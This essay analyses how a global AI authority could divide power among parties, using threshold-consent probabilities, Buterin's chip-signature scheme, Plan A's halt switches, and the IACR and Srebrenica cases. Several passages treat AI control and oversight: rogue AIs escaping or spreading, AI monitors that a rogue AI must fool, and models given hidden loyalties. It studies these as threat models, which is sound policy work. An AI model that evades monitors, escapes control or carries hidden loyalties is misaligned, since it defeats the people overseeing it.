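Whether many defenders would do better than one authority depends mostly on how many of them must fail for a catastrophe to happen, which probably varies with the danger. A thief who wants an advanced AI model needs only one badly guarded company, so every extra project adds another target. But extra projects also make hidden loyalties easier to find. Partly because of such opposing effects, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which Davidson co-wrote, describes the overall effect of centralizing as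 very unclear. Its best guess is that centralizing would be harmful on balance because it concentrates power.

How well independent defenders could handle a rogue AI loose in one country depends largely on whether it could do serious damage elsewhere before they reacted. The locations of most AI chips are known, and an AI that escaped in a country with few chips would have little computing power at first. It is unclear how much a more efficient AI could do with so few.

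The gap between the leading AI and the next best matters almost as much. At the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project saw several companies competing for the lead, and Buterin's argument depends on that kind of competition. Nobody knows whether the companies would stay close once AI was doing most of the research. Davidson's point about slow factories applies to industry today, but robots might change that.

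Two other numbers in the model are guesses. The evidence on shared errors makes it unreasonable to treat different AI systems as independent, but it isn't enough to estimate whether the chance of a shared failure is nearer 1 per cent or 20 per cent. The chance that someone would capture a central authority is no better known.

Most buildings still lack the filters and sensors that Buterin describes, most people have no AI adviser that is loyal only to them, and critical software still has serious bugs. Anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years therefore has a good reason to want the treaty on advanced hardware that Buterin also supports, since these defences may not be ready by then.

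The defences would still be worth building even if governments created a central authority. Whoever captured it would be much less dangerous to people who could filter their own air, secure their own computers and get honest advice from an AI that the authority did not control.

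## Whether authority can be divided without losing the power to act

Governments could also design a central authority so that capturing any one part of it would gain someone very little. Most such designs require several independent parties to agree before anyone can use the authority's powers. But any party whose consent is required can also stop the authority from acting when it should.

### Structured transparency

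Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" for his surveillance system. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate. Each decision-maker would see only the information they needed for a legitimate purpose, with names and other details removed where possible.

The permission rule hinders someone who wants to use the system's powers, while the limits on information hinder a spy who only wants to read its files. An AI authority would need both. An inspector looking for illegal training runs has to know how many chips a data center holds and whether they are training a model or serving customers, but not what the customers are asking. A foreign agency that recruited the inspector would therefore learn little about the customers.

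Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that does its official job very well and is "somewhat resistant" to other uses. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice. One drawback is that an inspector who sees only a summary may miss a new kind of cheating, because nobody knew in advance which details would reveal it.

### Chips that need three signatures

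Buterin describes a more concrete design in *d/acc* (2025), an essay on technologies that favour defence and spread power. Each industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that lets it keep running only if three major international bodies sign a digital permission every week, so any one of them could stop the chips by refusing. At least one of the three would have no military ties.

The signatures would not refer to particular chips, so signatures that authorized one chip would authorize all of them. Someone who captured a signatory could halt the world's AI, including their own, but could not shut down a rival's data centers while keeping their own running. This would remove one of the main reasons to capture an off switch. Governments would also find it hard to exempt their armed forces, as they probably would if the halt depended on law alone.

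Buterin describes a scheme that would make it possible to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical time. He would support it only if he became convinced that making people legally liable for the damage their AI does was not enough. The scheme would not cover laptops or phones. He considers it a stopgap because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

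The weekly interval is a problem in an emergency. If the three bodies refused to sign, the chips would keep running until the last permission expired, which would take three and a half days on average and up to a week. Hourly signatures would allow a faster shutdown, but a missed signature could then stop everything by accident within the hour.

The scheme also depends on the chip factories, because a government that controlled one could make chips without the secure component and run them without anyone's signature. Buterin suggests random inspections, which would have to include the factories as well as the data centers.

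### How many parties should have to agree?

A threshold rule requires the consent of at least *k* of *n* parties. Suppose each of five governments has an independent 10 per cent chance of being under a captor's control. A captured government supports every abuse and opposes every necessary action, while the others always vote correctly. An abuse then succeeds if at least *k* governments are captured, and a necessary action fails if at least *n* − *k* + 1 are captured.

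| Consent needed | Wrongful action | Wrongful blocking |
|---|---|---|
| A single government with no partners | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Two of five | 8% | 0.05% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

For example, there are ten ways to choose three governments out of five, so the chance that captors hold exactly three is 10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup>, or 0.81 per cent. Adding the chance that they hold four or five brings the total to about 0.86 per cent.

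Dividing authority does not have to weaken it. Requiring three of five governments to agree cuts both risks to about a twelfth of what they are with a single government. It may even be faster than relying on one government. If each government has an 80 per cent chance of answering within an hour, at least three of the five will do so 94 per cent of the time, but all five only 33 per cent of the time.

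These results assume that honest governments never make mistakes. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", which affects people who have the same goals but judge the evidence differently. If any one of them can act alone, the group does whatever its most mistaken member decides. This is a reason to avoid the any-one-of-five rule for irreversible actions, even if capture is unlikely.

The results also assume that the governments are independent. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a common-cause failure that compromises all five at once, such as a flaw in software they all use, the risk with three of five becomes

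0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.058,

or about 5.8 per cent. This is still better than 10 per cent, but most of the benefit has gone. More governments would hardly help. A rule of five out of nine would have a risk of only 0.09 per cent if they were independent, and 5.1 per cent with the shared flaw. It would be more useful to make sure that the original five used different software.

Powerful countries may also refuse to join on equal terms. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which considers how a coalition of countries should run the first AGI project, recommends giving each country a fixed share of the votes. With one vote per country, citizens of about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. With one vote per person, a country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.

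Unequal votes make capture easier, however. Suppose one of the five governments has 40 per cent of the votes, the others have 15 per cent each, and a decision needs a majority. A captor who holds the largest government then needs only one more. The chances of wrongful action and wrongful blocking each rise from 0.9 to 3.4 per cent. That increase may be acceptable if it gets the United States to take part, but the largest member would need the most protection against capture.

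### Plan A's two switches

Astral Codex Ten explains that under Plan A, either the United States or China could eventually halt the AI chips at any time. If each government has an independent 10 per cent chance of capture, the chance that at least one is captured and could order a wrongful halt is 1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup>, or 19 per cent. A necessary halt fails only if both are captured, which has a 1 per cent chance.

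In Buterin's scheme, any one of three bodies can cause a halt, so the chance of a wrongful halt is 27 per cent and the chance of a blocked one is 0.1 per cent. Both designs accept many more wrongful halts to make a blocked halt very unlikely.

A wrongful halt could be extremely expensive. In Plan A, AI does most of the work in the economy by the mid-2030s, so a halt would disrupt hospitals and food deliveries as well as research. Even at today's world output of about $120 trillion a year, losing half of it for one week would cost more than $1 trillion. A halt would also shut down any AI that was helping to stop cyberattacks or diseases.

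If the governments stopped the chips with software, they could restart them after settling the dispute. But Plan A also suggests putting some new American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed. Rebuilding them could take years, and a government that lost them because of a false alarm might well regard their destruction as an act of war.

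Whether either government should be able to order a halt alone depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let *H* be the harm from a wrongful halt, *B* the harm from blocking a necessary one, and *q* the chance that a halt becomes necessary. The expected harm is roughly 0.19*H* + 0.01*qB* if either government can order a halt, and 0.01*H* + 0.19*qB* if both must agree. Letting either act alone is therefore better when *H* is less than *qB*. If *q* is 10 per cent, for example, blocking a necessary halt has to be more than ten times as harmful as a wrongful halt.

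Anyone who thinks a rogue AI could cause human extinction will probably consider that condition easy to meet, though it becomes harder if a wrongful halt could start a nuclear war.

One possible compromise with five parties is to let any one of them order a 48-hour halt but require three to extend it. A captor would still have a 41 per cent chance of being able to cause a short halt, but only a 0.9 per cent chance of being able to prolong it. The rules would have to prevent one party from ordering a new halt every two days. The compromise would not work for Plan A's two governments, because if both had to agree to an extension, a government that was cheating could refuse.

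### A lost key

In the 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic society for cryptography, three trustees each held part of the key for counting the online votes, and all three parts were needed. The rule failed when one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part, according to *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*.

The association told its members, in a message that appears in *When your security is too secure*, that it had required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to decide the outcome or read individual votes. Without the missing part, recovering the result was technically impossible. According to heise online's *WTF*, the association started a new election and decided that two of the three would be enough in future.

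A two-of-three rule is easy to build. The secret is a number, marked by the point where a straight line crosses an axis, and each of the three trustees gets a different point on that line. Two points determine a line, so any two trustees can find the number, but one trustee alone learns nothing about it.

This association's members are among the world's leading experts on keys, and nobody was trying to sabotage the election. Buterin's chips would need 156 signatures a year. If each signature had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being late, the chance of an accidental worldwide halt would be 14 per cent each year.

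Requiring two signatures out of three would reduce that chance to about one in 6,400. But two captured bodies could then keep the chips running against the third's objections, which would raise the risk of a blocked halt from 0.1 to 2.8 per cent. The cryptologists made a similar trade, since two of their trustees can now do what the original rule was meant to prevent.

A permanently lost key could stop every AI data center until somebody replaced it, which is a more serious problem than having to repeat an election. Whoever could issue new keys at short notice would be an attractive target for capture.

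### Two keys in Bosnia

During the war in Bosnia, the United Nations and NATO both had to approve air strikes, an arrangement known as the "dual key". In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces attacked the town of Srebrenica, a UN safe area that a small Dutch battalion was protecting.

FAMA Collection's *BSA Offensive on the Safe Zone* traces one of the Dutch commander's requests for air support at Srebrenica. Officers in Tuzla and Sarajevo approved it and passed it to UN headquarters in Zagreb, while the UN's senior envoy, Yasushi Akashi, was in Dubrovnik. The town fell on 11 July, and Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys.

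A report by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015) says that participants at a later conference in The Hague, including some of the officials involved, agreed that the dual key had hampered an effective response. Joris Voorhoeve, the Dutch defence minister in 1995, said that air power could have deterred attacks on the safe areas, but that nobody had applied the threat systematically before August of that year.

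Nobody had captured the UN or NATO. UN officials had good reasons to hesitate, because the UN had peacekeepers on the ground and Bosnian Serb forces had taken hundreds of them hostage after air strikes in May. The threshold model assumes that honest parties always agree to necessary actions, but a government whose economy depended on AI would have similar reasons to hesitate before halting it. The true risk of blocking is therefore probably higher than in the table.

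The UN also had several levels of approval behind its one key. An AI authority with five members could face the same delay if each member's representative had to consult a minister, who had to consult a president. Governments could avoid some of this delay by letting their representatives order a short halt on their own judgment.

### Other ways to limit a captor

The simplest way to limit a central authority is to give it a narrow mandate. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose is mainly for halting dangerous AI development, so anyone who captured the body enforcing it would gain little power to levy taxes or command an army. Bostrom's argument also allows a narrow mandate, because it supports institutions that can prevent the devastation of civilization but need not be able to make states cooperate on anything else.

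A narrow mandate offers much less protection against a company that wants its competitors closed, and none against a rogue AI that only wants the authority to leave it alone. The mandate causes almost no delay while the danger is inside a known data center. But if the AI had spread to personal computers, the authority would have to ask governments for powers it lacked.

Expiry dates mainly hinder lobbyists and officials who benefit from the status quo. Forethought recommends that the first AGI project have explicitly interim rules, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after a set number of years. It expects people to design a better permanent arrangement once they have had more time to think and have advanced AI to help. Its precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite organization, which began under interim rules in 1964 and got permanent ones in 1973.

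An expiry date does not slow anyone down in an emergency, but renegotiation can take years. Cihon and colleagues, who also suggest expiry dates and periodic renegotiation, compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. If an AI agreement expired during talks that long, the world might have no global authority over AI for several years.

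A captor with enough power could also ignore the date. Buterin's weekly signatures are harder to ignore, because the chips stop by themselves when the permission runs out.

Governments could also separate inspection from enforcement. A faction that captured the enforcement body could not legally close a rival's data center unless the inspectors reported a violation, and corrupt inspectors could not close anything themselves. If each body independently has a 10 per cent chance of capture, there is a 1 per cent chance that both are captured and can act wrongfully, and a 19 per cent chance that at least one is captured and can block justified action. These odds are the reverse of those for Plan A's halt.

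This separation can make enforcement very slow. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found in September 2005 that Iran had broken its nuclear safeguards agreement, but the UN Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. A 15-month delay may be tolerable for uranium enrichment, but a response that slow would be useless against an AI that was copying itself. An AI authority could let its inspectors order a short halt and leave longer penalties to the other body.

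According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would also have AI systems from other companies and countries watch the most advanced AIs and report anything suspicious to people. This would mainly protect against a rogue AI or a company that has given its models a hidden loyalty. The monitors would be fast, but people would have to review their reports.

Suppose each of five monitors wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000, and the AIs take ten million actions a day. If a report from any one monitor is enough, people have to review about 5,000 false alarms a day. If three monitors have to agree and their mistakes are independent, they raise about one false alarm every 27 years, but a rogue AI has to fool only three monitors instead of all five. Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, so the real results would be worse.

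Requiring a human to make the final decision guards against both a rogue AI and a leader who wants to misuse an obedient one. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* warns that government AI could be unwaveringly obedient, with no fear of prosecution and no crises of conscience. Human officials do fear prosecution and have crises of conscience, and some refuse illegal orders. But their approval will be a formality if the AI controls what they know.

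Waiting for a person could take minutes or hours, which might be too long if an AI were spreading quickly. LawAI argues for an earlier check. Congress could be required to approve major government uses of AI, much as the US Senate has to confirm the president's senior officials. Approval could take months without slowing the response to an emergency, because it would happen before the system was in service.

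### Could the parties collude?

These calculations all assume that a captor has to win over each party separately. Critics of Plan A are more worried that the parties would make a deal with each other. Even without a captor, the American and Chinese governments could agree to keep the inspections, drop the promises of privacy, and share the benefits.

One critic compares Plan A to the hope that if several misaligned AIs competed for power, some of them would side with humanity. In both cases, those who hold power can do better by bargaining with one another at everyone else's expense. The critic wants a plan whose design would prevent its participants from colluding, but does not know of one and doubts that voters would insist on it.

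No threshold rule can prevent collusion, because the colluding parties have all the consent they need. The United States and China would find it hard to agree on anything that gave one of them a permanent advantage, but they could much more easily agree to read their own citizens' conversations with AI, or to keep other countries from catching up.

The people most likely to suffer from such a deal should therefore have some votes. A smaller country could object to being shut out, and Buterin's non-military body could object to a deal that suited only the armed forces. But neither can do much if the two superpowers can act without them, and a superpower may refuse to join if it needs their agreement to act.

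Forethought instead prefers a coalition of democracies. One reason is a survey in 24 countries, in which 64 per cent of people approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with only 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a multinational project. But such a coalition would leave out China, whose participation any worldwide halt would need.

Having several governments still helps if one of them becomes authoritarian, because the others can oppose it. It helps least if they all become authoritarian together, which is another kind of common-cause failure.

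### Limits under pressure

An emergency is also a good excuse for removing limits. Bostrom mentions Daniel Ellsberg's claim that for much of the Cold War, US presidents delegated the authority to launch nuclear weapons several levels down the chain of command. Even more officers had the physical ability to launch them. If Ellsberg is right, control of these weapons was much looser than the public believed, because a slow response seemed more dangerous than an unauthorised one.

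The cryptologists and the UN both relaxed their rules after a failure. The cryptologists required fewer keys. After Srebrenica fell, the UN transferred its key from its civilian envoy to a general, and NATO began a large bombing campaign at the end of August.

Both changes were probably improvements. But they suggest that thresholds will tend to fall over time, because everyone notices when a rule blocks a necessary action, while people may never learn of the abuses it prevents. After one late response to a rogue AI, governments would face great pressure to let a single official act alone.

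The designers of a global AI authority could make its division of power harder to undo by deciding in advance how the rules can change. For example, if three of five governments can order a halt, it might take all five to lower that number, and the change might not take effect for a year. A bad rule would also take longer to change, so the original rule would have to let the authority act quickly enough in the emergencies its designers could foresee.
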